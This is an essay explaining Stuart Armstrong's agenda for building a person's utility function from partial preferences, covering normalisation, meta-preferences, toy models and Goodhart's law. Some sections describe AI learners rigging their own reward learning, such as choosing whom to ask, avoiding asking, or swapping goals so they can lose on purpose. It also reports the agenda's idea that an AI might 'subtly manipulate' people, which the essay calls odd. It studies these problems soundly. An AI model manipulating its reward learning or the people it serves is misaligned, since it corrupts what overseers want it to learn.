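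A reader asked whether one-step hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose. Armstrong replied that they do a bit of both. He expected answers to unfamiliar questions to contradict each other more than answers to everyday ones, but not to be random. His reply doesn't fit easily with his view that the voter facing an authoritarian government has no preference to discover. One of his prompts asks whether a newly found tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, which few people have considered. A short prompt limits how much the questioner shapes the answer, but the person may still form the preference only when asked.

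Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) have studied this influence as a possible tool. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they ran human studies on whether people can be led to express their preferences in ways that better fit the model a learning algorithm assumes. Armstrong, by contrast, wanted reactions as close as possible to what the person would have thought anyway.

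### Conditional preferences, extreme cases and "natural"

Some preferences depend on conditions. Wanting to eat something different from the week's other meals is harmless, but "if I hear a convincing argument for X, I want to prefer X" would let a persuasive machine make the person prefer almost anything. Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if its condition could be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person. He also gives more weight to conditional preferences that fit a consistent story of who the person is or wants to be, and relies on machine learning to judge the fit.

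People also mispredict their own future tastes. Someone may want apples today and expect to want them tomorrow, but then want oranges. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, Armstrong calls this a known problem with one-step hypotheticals and a strong practical reason to assess preferences over time.

The agenda allows questions about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or a world where plants are conscious, but gives the answers less weight because the usual connotations may no longer hold. A conscious plant, for example, may not be a plant in the ordinary sense. The lower weight is the designer's assumption, since the person may feel completely certain of her answers. Some of these preferences also rest on factual errors, as when people wrongly imagine that reaching a goal would bring them lasting satisfaction.

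The agenda gives ambiguous extreme situations a slightly negative value, which other considerations can outweigh. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong explained that where moral categories break down, a large loss seems more likely than a large gain. He did not object to a hugely transformed future where those categories still applied.

Other concepts, such as the agenda's example of "natural", lose their clear meaning in almost any unusual environment. People who use the word often assume that natural things are healthy, traditional and non-polluting. None of these is what "natural" means, but all of them are easier to apply in a new environment, so the agenda uses them to preserve part of the preference. Someone who objects to artificial genetic modification because of the laboratory technique might accept selective breeding that achieved the same result, while someone who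 is wary of redesigning living things in general would object to both. The connotations suggest possible readings, but the observer still has to find out which one the person cares about.

### A learner that steers the answers

The discussion so far has assumed that the questioner only wants accurate answers. An AI that will also be scored by the utility function it is learning has a reason to prefer answers that make a high score easier to get. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) described a conflict between learning future values and following current ones, which gives such agents a motive to manipulate the learning.

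Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when this can happen. In their main example, a child asks one parent what career to pursue and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. The child's power over the outcome depends on what it knows about the parents:

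| The child's beliefs about the parents | What choosing a parent can do | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing, since both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | Change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decide the career | Riggable |

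Learning is unriggable if the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might learn is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the agent's environment μ, so that the agent's actions can reveal that function but not change it. After a history h of actions and observations, the probability of a reward function R is then the sum of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h) over all possible environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse can fail, but any unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough.

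Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a certain loss. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. The child who knows what both parents will say still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father yields at most 1. Yet asking the father would have scored 1 point more by either reward function, 10 instead of 9 by the banker's and 1 instead of 0 by the doctor's. Armstrong and Leike's team proved that any riggable process can produce such a loss after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

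Unriggable learning rules out such losses but not all manipulation. For example, suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap this goal for making its own side lose. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

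The proposed remedy is for the agent to learn from what would have happened without it. If people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write that function itself. Doing so is pointless if they instead tell it to maximise the function that would have been there had they never turned it on, because writing its own gives it no information about that function.

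Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step cost 0.1. The standard agent adopted the goal named by the first parent it asked, and was undecided until then. The counterfactual agent took the right goal to be whatever the mother would have said. The table compares their best policies, with the last two columns scored by the mother's answer:

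| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behaviour | Its own estimate | Its actual score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Known: both say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown: all four combinations equally likely | Asks the father because he is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

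In the second case, the standard agent could predict that asking would make it a doctor, so it never asked. Without an answer, it counted each career as 50% likely to be right, so becoming a banker was worth an expected 5 points, more than the 1 point for becoming a doctor after asking.

The mother's answer counts as correct only because the researchers made visiting her the default behaviour. The counterfactual method stops the agent from choosing whom to learn from, so the designers have to choose for it. Armstrong makes a similar choice in the agenda when he defines someone's preferences by her reactions to short first prompts around a fixed time, so that an AI should gain nothing by changing her mind later. But Armstrong and Leike's team warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must decide a lot in advance. They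 would also have to define "asking" and "parent", which brings back the symbol grounding problem.

### Reading a mind in more than one way

Mental models seem to offer a way around the 2017 impossibility result, which applies to observers who see only behaviour. Two people could behave identically in every situation but have different mental models, and under the agenda they would then have different preferences. Armstrong acknowledged that this conflicts with some versions of functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. He also called the use of mental models to define preferences a normative assumption, since nothing in nature requires anyone to count these features of the brain as preferences.

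Even with this assumption, someone still has to find the features. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. Black-box access reveals only its behaviour, white-box access also reveals its internal workings, and structured white-box access adds labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences" to those workings. Many internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, and many sets of labels can likewise fit the same mechanism.

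Suppose an engineer can follow every step of a program but has lost the names of its modules. Observations enter two of the modules, and both feed a third that selects actions. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" leaves the diagram unchanged. The engineer could also shrink these two modules to wires and put everything else in the action selector. This is almost the same as the indifferent planner from the 2017 proof, whose behaviour ignores its reward function. If the engineer instead expands "preferences" to fill the program, the result is the greedy planner or its opposite. Armstrong argues that simplicity again favours the readings that put nearly everything in one module, because they don't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins.

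One commenter objected that such boundaries add little complexity and that dividing a program into modules often makes it simpler to describe. In a hockey game, for example, knowing what each team wants makes it easy to explain why the players change direction when the teams swap ends. Armstrong accepted that preferences might be a simple abstraction even for a machine that doesn't share people's understanding of each other, and thought researchers should investigate this empirically. His case for the opposite view relies on diagrams and the earlier theorem, and he offers no new proof about brains.

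Access to the mind's internal workings still helps, because it can distinguish the two versions of Alice the poker player, who make the same call through different calculations. To rule out the remaining bad interpretations, Armstrong proposed "structural assumptions", which extend normative assumptions to beliefs and other parts of the mind. Examples are that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that a sudden change in preferences usually comes with a personal crisis, and that a red face and shouting indicate anger. People have to supply these assumptions explicitly, because observation alone doesn't show which parts of the mechanism are beliefs, preferences or biases. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough for an algorithm to sort a brain into sensible parts. In his pessimistic scenario, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled that even a large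 number of examples can't separate them.

A preference may also not be a part of the brain at all. Another commenter suggested that onlookers might calculate preferences from many parts of a mechanism, even if the mechanism never does that calculation itself. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. If so, there is no set of true preferences stored in a person's head for an AI to check its answer against.

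Successful prediction can't settle this either. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines someone who feels fear and disgust together only when she is cold. An observer who treats the combination as a single feature called "cold" can use it to predict the temperature, even though the person herself has no such concept. The observer's symbol is well grounded, but it isn't part of her mental model, and the agenda defines her preferences by her own models. Armstrong expected shared language and people's natural understanding of each other to keep such interpretations similar in typical situations. That is a good reason to rely on human judgement in ordinary life, but a weaker one in the unfamiliar situations the agenda was meant to handle.

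### Wei Dai's objection

Armstrong suggested in the agenda that standard machine learning could extend each partial preference to all possible worlds. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that he valued positive conscious experiences but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind having one. He thought this was a very hard philosophical problem and could not see how standard machine learning would solve it. He proposed instead to understand what people are doing when they "do philosophy", and then perhaps program or teach an AI to do the same.

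Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to the earlier step of symbol grounding, and especially to the web of connotations. He also agreed that machine learning was "not up to the task yet, at all".

Moving the problem to that step does not make it easier. An observer can use a thermometer to test whether a feeling of heat stands for temperature, but nobody has an independent instrument for positive experience. In people, the connotations of positive experience include smiling, saying that one is happy and having a working human brain. An arbitrary physical system may have only some of these, or none, and the web of connotations doesn't determine which ones matter. Even a system that predicted human judgements about happiness perfectly would have to extend them to cases where people have no settled judgement.

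## Combining partial preferences into one utility function

By this stage an observer would have a person's weighted reactions to a vast number of short prompts. An AI could not act on this list, because it covers only a few of the situations the AI might face and many of the reactions conflict. The agenda's second part sets out steps for turning the list into U_H. Armstrong presents them as one possible construction, specific enough for others to criticise. In the interview with the Future of Life Institute, he explained that the steps have defaults, so the procedure produces an answer even for someone without strong views on how to combine preferences. People with such views can override many of the defaults.

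### Grouping and extending

Suppose a woman avoids a certain alley after dark, hides her phone on the night bus and has two locks on her door. A utility function could match these preferences by penalising only that alley, a visible phone on that bus and a missing lock. It would fit every recorded preference but be useless in other situations, a failure known in machine learning as overfitting. The agenda therefore groups preferences whose concepts have similar connotations, then extends each group to every possible world. A fear of being mugged might become a dislike of pain, violence, violation and theft in general. The extended preference applies in all situations but covers only one concern, so it would rank two equally safe worlds as equal even if she were lonely in one of them.

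Armstrong expected clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups of similar items, to do much of this work. Some of the labels could come from the person's own meta-preferences. Someone who wants to be free of bias has some idea of what a bias is, and an algorithm could use that idea to separate her biases from her other preferences. Armstrong compared the process to how Jacob Falkovich used a spreadsheet to find a life partner. Falkovich chose the subgoals, compared candidates two at a time on each one, and turned the comparisons into scores. The agenda also turns comparisons into scores, but machine learning chooses the subgoals.

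Wei Dai's objection about conscious experience concerned this extension step. In his reply, Armstrong also said he was unsure whether preferences need to be extended before they are combined, and one of his later toy models omits this step.

### Putting preferences on one scale

Doubling every score in a utility function leaves its ranking unchanged but doubles its influence in a sum. The observer therefore has to "normalise" the preferences (put them on a common scale) before multiplying each one by its weight and adding up the results.

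Suppose someone is choosing a snack and cares about taste, with a weight of 4, and health, with a weight of 2. Both preferences already run from 0 to 1:

| Option | Taste | Health | 4 × taste + 2 × health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Fruit | 0.4 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Cake wins, with fruit close behind.

This example uses min-max normalisation, which gives each preference's worst option 0 and its best option 1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* also defines a mean-max version, which gives the average 0 and the best option 1. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* explains the difference in terms of how much utility a player would give up to change who makes the decisions. The min-max unit is the amount a player would give up to take over from a nemesis who always chooses the worst option. The mean-max unit is the amount they would give up to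 take over from someone who chooses at random.

Armstrong long preferred mean-max. He saw no clear reason for the worst possible outcome to affect the scale, and thought that letting it do so could invite extortion. But an average depends on which options are on the list. The next table recalculates the snack scores, leaving out constants that are the same for every option:

| Method | Cake | Fruit | Nothing | Choice |
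|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 4 | 3.6 | 1.2 | Cake |
| Mean-max | 7.50 | 7.29 | 2.57 | Cake |
| Mean-max, with apples and pears listed separately | 7.27 | 8.62 each | 3.43 | Fruit |

Listing apples and pears separately adds a second healthy option, which raises the average health score and reduces the gap between the best option and the average from 0.47 to 0.35. Mean-max compensates by stretching the health scale, so fruit now ranks above cake, although neither the person nor the food has changed. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong still liked the idea of giving each preference an equal chance to move the outcome away from a random one, but acknowledged that the "random policy" was not well defined.

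Armstrong expected a weighted sum to settle most contradictions, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites. In the agenda's example, an altruist with murderous tendencies could combine charity work with aggressive online games. But a compromise wins only if it scores well enough, and fruit, the compromise between taste and health, still loses under min-max. Armstrong thought neglected preferences would do better in the long run, when people might have the energy of billions of galaxies to use. Most preferences gain less from each extra unit of resources, so at some point the next unit raises the sum more if it goes to a preference that has had nothing.

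### Identity preferences

Armstrong was happy to add up preferences about the world. If reducing poverty competes with reducing the risk of human extinction, he can work on whichever does more good, even if he never gets to the other. But he also values being generous and reading interesting books, and he would complain if maximizing the total meant never reading again. These are identity preferences, which concern the kind of person someone is. Wanting to understand black holes yourself is an identity preference, while wanting some human to understand them is a preference about the world.

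Armstrong considered identity preferences more fragile, so by default the agenda combines them with a smooth minimum. This is an average in which low scores count for more than high ones. For two preferences with scores U₁ and U₂ and weights w₁ and w₂, Armstrong's formula is:

(w₁e^(−U₁)U₁ + w₂e^(−U₂)U₂) / (e^(−U₁) + e^(−U₂))

With the original snack scores and weights, fruit gets 1.74, cake 1.08 and nothing 0.43. Fruit also ranks first under a strict minimum, which compares only each option's lower score. That score is 0.4 for fruit and 0 for both cake and nothing.

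Ranking by minimum, unlike ranking by sum, depends on where each scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every health score doesn't change the ranking by sum. But it raises cake's lower score to 1 and leaves fruit's at 0.4, so cake now wins under the strict minimum. Armstrong suggested that the person's idea of the status quo could help to set the zero. An observer could also make an identity preference matter more or less by moving its zero instead of changing its weight.

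The two categories are only a starting point, because the person's own exchange rate between preferences is supposed to override them. How a preference is treated ultimately depends on whether the person would want to trade it away or keep some of it whatever happens. For the snack, this may depend on whether they see healthy eating as part of who they are.

### How meta-preferences change the weights

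The same person might wish they cared less about taste. If this meta-preference halves the weight of taste, from 4 to 2, cake scores 2, fruit 2.8 and nothing 1.2 in the weighted sum, so fruit ranks highest.

Armstrong worked out an earlier version of this step in 2018, in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, using the example of someone torn between eating bacon and staying slim. Other values can add to a preference's weight by endorsing it or subtract from it by rejecting it, but its weight never falls below zero. Someone who thinks "I'm not worried about my weight" cares less about being slim, but that doesn't mean they want to be fat. Likewise, a strong enough meta-preference could reduce the weight of taste to zero, leaving fruit with 2, nothing with 1.2 and cake with 0, but it could not make the person seek out food that tastes bad.

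People can also have preferences about their meta-preferences. The agenda arranges preferences in levels, and a preference may refer only to levels below its own. The procedure combines the preferences at the top level first, uses the result to adjust the weights on the level below, and repeats this down to the lowest level, so every weight is final before it affects another. Being on a higher level doesn't make a preference stronger, so a vague wish to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not override a strong love for a particular person.

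Without this ordering, some weights never reach a stable value. "All simple meta-preferences should be penalised" is itself a simple meta-preference, so it can cancel its own weight. It then penalises nothing, so its weight returns and the cycle repeats. "I want a simple moral system" is also simple, but it could instead strengthen itself every time the procedure applies it.

Armstrong's 2018 post dealt with such loops by trying every order and averaging the results. Suppose two values each have a weight of 1, and each subtracts its weight from the other's. Whichever is applied first keeps its weight of 1 and reduces the other to 0, so averaging the two orders gives both a weight of 0.5. This method always produces an answer, but Armstrong wrote that there was "no real insight here". The 2019 agenda leaves some self-contradictory preferences out of U_H.

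The most common self-referential preference is the wish not to be told what to do. If an AI announced what someone really wanted, many people would reject the answer whatever it was. Armstrong pointed out that an objection that applies equally to every answer gives the AI no reason to choose one over another, so the AI might as well ignore it. If people object more strongly in some circumstances than in others, the AI could try to reduce the objection. The agenda suggests involving the person in constructing U_H so that they are more willing to accept it. It also suggests that designers confident that U_H is safe might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" the person towards it. This proposal is odd because the agenda takes great care to stop the AI from manipulating people while it learns what they want.

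Other critics doubted that meta-preferences deserve so much influence. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Charlie Steiner argued that when people describe how to reason about values, they often say things that would be disastrous for an AI to act on. Steiner thought the agenda had to rely on such statements because its AI never builds a single model of the person that could keep everything consistent, and instead keeps returning to separate answers, each given without memory of the others.

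Wei Dai made a similar point in response to an earlier outline of the theory, arguing that using someone's own meta-preferences might work for a careful moral philosopher, but that many people's meta-preferences seem terrible. Armstrong replied that for those people he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This might lead to better results, but the designer, not the person, would then decide which meta-preferences to trust.

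### Preferences about the method

Some people also care about how the synthesis itself works. A philosopher might want higher-level preferences or simple principles to get extra weight. The procedure first combines these wishes using the standard method, even if the person dislikes that method, then uses the result to change how it combines everything else.

The agenda allows preferences about the process of building U_H but not about its final form. For example, it allows "simple preferences should be given extra weight" but not "U_H should be simple". The 2018 post shows why preferences about the final form cause trouble. It describes people who believe the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing (total utilitarianism) and who strongly prefer a utility function that is 100% total utilitarian to one that is 99.99%. Because they care about the function as a whole, a procedure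 that adjusts one weight at a time cannot easily satisfy them.

Armstrong also argued, in *Toy model #6*, that someone's rational preferences should dominate their others only if that person puts great weight on being rational. People don't always change their minds just because they can't find the flaw in an argument, and Armstrong thought that was reasonable, especially for people who aren't very good at arguing.

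Philosophers often prefer a neater approach, in which a person keeps revising their preferences and meta-preferences until they are all consistent with one another, a state called reflective equilibrium. In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, Armstrong objected that some very poor sets of preferences easily meet this standard, including flat ones, under which nothing matters. He also thought that if very different people ended up with similar results, as they might, the process would have discarded much of what made their preferences different.

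### Trying the steps on toy models

In 2019 Armstrong began a series of posts testing the steps on small artificial problems. He planned to end it with a full model that would derive U_H from a simple algorithm standing in for a human. The first post, *Toy model piece 1*, redefined partial preferences, but Armstrong later marked that version as obsolete.

*Toy model piece 2* describes worlds of 100 people that differ only in how many are smiling. One partial preference is for more smiles. The other is against almost everyone smiling, because that would be creepy, and its penalty grows with each smile above 94. With mean-max normalisation and equal weights, Armstrong found that the best world has exactly 94 people smiling. The first preference decides the ranking of most worlds, while the second rules out the few that it penalises heavily.

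The weights hardly matter in this case. Each extra smile adds 0.02 to the first preference, but each one above 94 also subtracts about 4.8 from the second. The best number of smiles jumps from 94 to 100 only when the weight of the second preference falls below 21/5050, or about 1/240, of the weight of the first. The second preference has this much influence because it ranks most worlds equally. Its average world is therefore almost as good as its best, so mean-max greatly stretches its scale.

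The result changes when Armstrong reverses both preferences, so that one is for fewer smiles and the other is satisfied only by worlds where nearly everyone smiles. With equal weights, the best world now has no smiles. The best number of smiles stays at 0 until the preference for near-universal smiling has about 1.93 times the weight of the other, and then it jumps to 100. Armstrong found this acceptable, and even desirable, because he thought a preference that only rules out a few worlds should usually be satisfied, while one that requires a particular world should rarely be.

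Armstrong considered this arithmetic a fallback. He thought the conflict should be settled by looking at meta-preferences and connotations. People may value smiles as a sign of happiness, and find universal smiling creepy because they suspect something unnatural is causing it. In that case, a world where everyone was happy for ordinary reasons might satisfy both preferences.

By September 2019 Armstrong had decided that normalising and adding was not good enough. *Toy model piece 5* considers five options, A to E, and five partial preferences of equal weight: A over B, B over C, A over C, B over D, and B over E. Under the old method, each preference adds half a point to the preferred option and subtracts half a point from the other. A is preferred twice, for a total of 1. B is preferred three times and rejected once, so it also scores 1, even though the only direct comparison between the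 two favours A. If the person also preferred B to a new option F, B would score higher than A just because it had been preferred to more options.

The old method also counts the same information twice. With only "A over B" and "B over C", A scores 1 more than C. Adding "A over C", which already follows from the other two, increases the gap to 2.

Armstrong's alternative treats each preference as a spring between two options that pulls their scores towards a certain gap. For a preference of weight w, that gap is w. The procedure chooses the scores that minimise the total strain, where the strain on each spring is the square of the difference between the actual gap and the desired one. Heavier preferences count for more in the total, so a weight affects both the size of the desired gap and the importance of matching it. Armstrong thought that a larger gap and greater importance usually go together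 for humans.

In the example, three springs connect A, B and C, each trying to hold a gap of 1. They can't all succeed, because if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, A must be 2 above C. If x is the gap between neighbouring options, the total strain is 2(1 − x)² + (1 − 2x)², which is smallest when x is 2/3. The table compares the two methods, with B set to 0 in both:

| Option | Normalise and add | Least strain |
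|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.67 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −2 | −0.67 |
| D | −1.5 | −1 |
| E | −1.5 | −1 |

A is now above B, and the gap between A and C is 4/3. This is between the gap of 2 that "A over B" and "B over C" would produce by themselves and the gap of 1 that "A over C" would produce alone. The method can also handle circular preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all equally strongly, the least strained solution gives all three the same score.

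The springs give a single set of scores, apart from a constant added to all of them, only when a chain of comparisons connects the options. If a person had compared only A with C and B with D, nothing would determine whether A was better than B. Armstrong filled this gap by giving each connected group the same average score. A and B would then tie because of this rule, not because the person thinks they are equally good.

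These examples show that reasonable methods can disagree even when there are only a few options. When a reader later asked for open problems, Armstrong suggested the full toy model and said that getting its ideas to work better, or more generally, would be ideal.

### Why produce a utility function at all?

Armstrong wanted U_H to be a utility function mainly because utility functions tend to stay the same when an agent can modify itself, though he claimed no special admiration for them and human preferences are nothing like one. Someone who prefers cake to fruit, fruit to crisps and crisps to cake might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original snack and less money. An agent that can change its own preferences has a reason to remove such cycles, and Armstrong thought this would push both AIs and people towards utility functions. He expected human preferences to become stable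 fairly soon in any case, so it seemed better to choose a good stable form deliberately than to start with an unstable one and let it change unpredictably.

A utility function, like the reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning, is also easier to transfer to another agent or a new situation than other ways of representing goals.

Several readers of the agenda were not convinced. One agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary and might produce a utility function, but doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object. Suppose a designer wants a robot to be "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction, and has a detector that scores how corrigible a decision process is. A utility function over states of the world can't use that score directly. The designer has to work out which decision process each state of the world contains, then convert the detector's score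 into utility, and either step could introduce a mistake. The same reader allowed that scoring whole histories of the world might be the only way to keep a goal stable as an agent gets smarter.

Another reader asked what U_H would take as its input. The designer of a simple grid world lists its states in advance, but nobody has said what the states of the real world are, or whether they include the AI's own internal workings. An AI might learn a suitable description as it goes, but the reader didn't see how this could help if the utility function had to be fixed from the start.

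*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more fundamental objection that preferences leave out much of the meaning of human values, and that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale can measure them. A person might be unable to rank a career in music against one in medicine, yet not consider them equally good. Any utility function has to rank one above the other or rate them equal. Armstrong's rule for unconnected groups does this by assigning numbers to comparisons the person has never made.

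The argument from stability is also weakened by the fact that a badly built utility function would be just as stable as a good one. Wei Dai worried that Armstrong's scheme would lock in people's values before anyone had worked out how to answer philosophical questions reliably. Armstrong admits that moral growth is hard to accommodate. People could still change their behaviour as they learned new facts, and the designers might allow values to change within set limits. But an AI would see such changes as inefficient, so the designers would need to build in a strong reason to keep them.

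### Combining different people's functions

The agenda only covers constructing U_H for one person. The synthesis should filter out preferences that depend on false beliefs, but a selfish or bigoted person will still have a selfish or bigoted utility function. Armstrong discussed how to handle this in a separate short post, *Combining individual preference utility functions*.

The obvious method is to weight each person's function by how strongly they feel and add the results. Armstrong worried that many preferences are about what other people do or experience, so a sum may give a majority too much power. Suppose two people would each gain 0.6 from seeing a third suffer, and the third would lose 1. The combined gain of 1.2 exceeds the loss, so a simple sum favours the suffering.

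Armstrong considered removing all preferences about other people. That would solve this problem, but it would also remove the wish for others to have basic human rights, along with most preferences about society and culture. He was more interested in removing only anti-altruistic preferences, such as wanting others to suffer. In the example, the two gains of 0.6 would disappear and the loss of 1 would remain, so the third person would be left in peace. People could still want to punish someone to deter crime or give a victim retribution, but not for the sake of justice in the abstract.

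The boundary is hard to draw. Wanting higher status for oneself looks acceptable, unlike wanting lower status for others, but status is relative, so the two may be equivalent. Armstrong nevertheless thought a majority might accept the rule in a negotiation, because people often care more about their own lives than about controlling other people's. He also said in the agenda that there are strong game-theoretic reasons for such a rule, but didn't explain them.

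Adding different people's functions together also brings back the problem of scale. One commenter on the post proposed measuring how much each person would lose, compared with their own best outcome, if a randomly chosen member of the group decided everything. Dividing each function by that loss would give everyone the same amount at stake. The commenter said this method resists threats and gives the same answer if every function is copied, but its results can jump suddenly.

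## Checking whether the resulting utility function can be trusted

Armstrong designed the synthesis to produce a utility function from almost any set of preferences, so getting a result is no evidence that the result is good. He also regarded U_H as something people construct rather than discover, so in his view there is no true answer to compare it with. He thought it would be highly dangerous to rely on finding a correct function. Some moral realists, who think moral questions have right answers whatever anyone believes, expect one to exist, but he pointed out that they offer no effective way to find it. He hoped that the many arbitrary choices in the synthesis would not matter much, because every reasonable version would avoid disaster.

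### Preferences that block disasters

Much of the protection is supposed to come from the person's own preferences. Suppose the procedure extends someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth so badly that together they favour killing everyone. Any strong preference the person has against killing everyone also enters the calculation and pushes the result away from that outcome.

The opposing preference lowers the score of killing everyone but doesn't rule it out. If the bad combination gains 8 points from everyone's death and the opposing preference subtracts 10, the AI leaves people alive, but it would not if the gain were 12. The procedure also has to extend "don't kill everyone" correctly to strange cases, such as replacing people with digital copies.

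*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) offers some support for relying on prohibitions. It argues that what people reject is easier to learn than what they prefer, because rejections are separate and finite, while positive preferences are inexhaustible and depend on one another. But a prohibition can be too narrow. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, Armstrong (2019) warned that an AI told to avoid X will tend to do almost exactly what it would have done anyway, while narrowly avoiding X.

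Armstrong found it odd to ask whether U_H could be a disaster, because if U_H already combines all of a person's preferences, it is hard to see by what other standard it could be judged bad. His answer was that some concerns do not fit the format of partial preferences, such as the fear of a "siren world" that looks wonderful to anyone inspecting it but is actually terrible. People only partly understand such concerns, and rewriting them as ordinary meta-preferences could leave out what people are worried about.

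The agenda therefore keeps some global meta-preferences outside the synthesis. Designers would turn a few of them into formal criteria and check U_H against these, or have an AI do so during the construction. Armstrong also thought a "Last Judge", a final check before anyone acts on the result, could be sensible, especially if the harm from a mistake would outweigh the benefit of perfection. He warned designers to notice when they were overriding the person's wishes with their own, though he thought this might be inevitable because most people have never thought deeply about combining preferences.

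Armstrong also suggested running the synthesis in complicated toy environments and comparing the results with what the designers expected. This might reveal criteria nobody had thought of. His 2019 toy models tested only individual steps, so they could not provide this check.

### Would a rough version be good enough?

A real AI could only estimate U_H. Armstrong called the estimate V_H and accepted that it would probably differ greatly from U_H by many formal measures, but he argued that it would still avoid terrible outcomes. An AI might, for example, consider ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people can see that this conflicts with what people want, and a very intelligent AI should see it even more clearly. Armstrong found it hard to imagine a failure that people would recognise as contrary to U_H but such an AI would not.

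One reader objected that this argument treats the AI's intelligence as a reason to trust a utility function built separately from the AI. As the reader understood the agenda, a custom-built procedure would produce the function, and the designers would then give it to the AI. In that case, an AI with a badly built function could understand that people would hate the outcome and pursue it anyway.

Armstrong replied that he meant an AI that does the approximating itself. Its designers would supply a way to ground symbols, a definition of the ideal synthesis and a set of valid ways to approximate it. The AI would then use its intelligence to get as close to the ideal as it could. The reader accepted this version of the argument, provided that the ideal synthesis is a good definition of human preferences. Asked how anyone could be confident of that, Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda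 and agreed that more research was needed.

That condition matters because a smarter AI would also reproduce any flaw in the definition more faithfully. The argument covers only failures that people would recognise if someone described them.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A university department that rewards staff for the number of papers they publish may get more papers but worse research. If V_H is an imperfect stand-in for U_H, an AI that maximises V_H might do similar damage on a much larger scale.

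*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when this happens, building on a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In the model, resources are limited and the proxy omits some features of the world that people may care about. As optimisation approaches the proxy's maximum, every omitted feature falls to its lowest possible level, because the resources that sustained it can go to features the proxy includes.

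In Neth's example, the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. An AI that maximises only happiness ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 units of each, its total value falls from 6 to 4.25. But if it starts with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so maximising even a poor proxy can improve a bad situation.

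Neth shows that maximising a proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now if the proxy omits some feature and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. The result doesn't specify how soon this happens. Neth also considers telling an AI to learn people's preferences instead, but thinks this is no easier than constructing a proxy.

As a remedy, Armstrong proposed including people's uncertainty about their values in the utility function itself. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag, losing 1 point per turn and 100 points if it runs over a baby. It avoids the baby but crushes some vases that its designers forgot to mention. The designers could instead tell it that about one in six unfamiliar objects matters, and that it loses 10 points for crushing one that does. The robot's best route then loses 9 points for time and passes over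 two unfamiliar objects, for an expected score of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3.

People may also underestimate how many things they care about. In a later version of the example, the designers revise their estimate from one in twelve to one in nine and then to one in six, while the correct figure is one in three. A robot that notices the pattern in their corrections can reach one in three before they do, and will then risk crushing only one object.

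In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Armstrong described an agent with 1,000 units of resources to spend on 1,005 variables. People care about five known variables and 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. Each variable's value is the square root of what the agent spends on it. If all variables are equally expensive to raise, the best spending gives these values:

| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each of the other 1,000 |
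|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 that matter | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of the 105 that matter | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Armstrong preferred the minimum because he thought human value was fragile, meaning that losing one important thing could ruin everything else. Maximising the minimum differs more from maximising the average when some variables are 40 times harder to raise. An agent maximising the average nearly ignores these harder variables. But if there are 40 of them, the chance that people care about at least one is about 99%, so an agent maximising the minimum has to raise them all.

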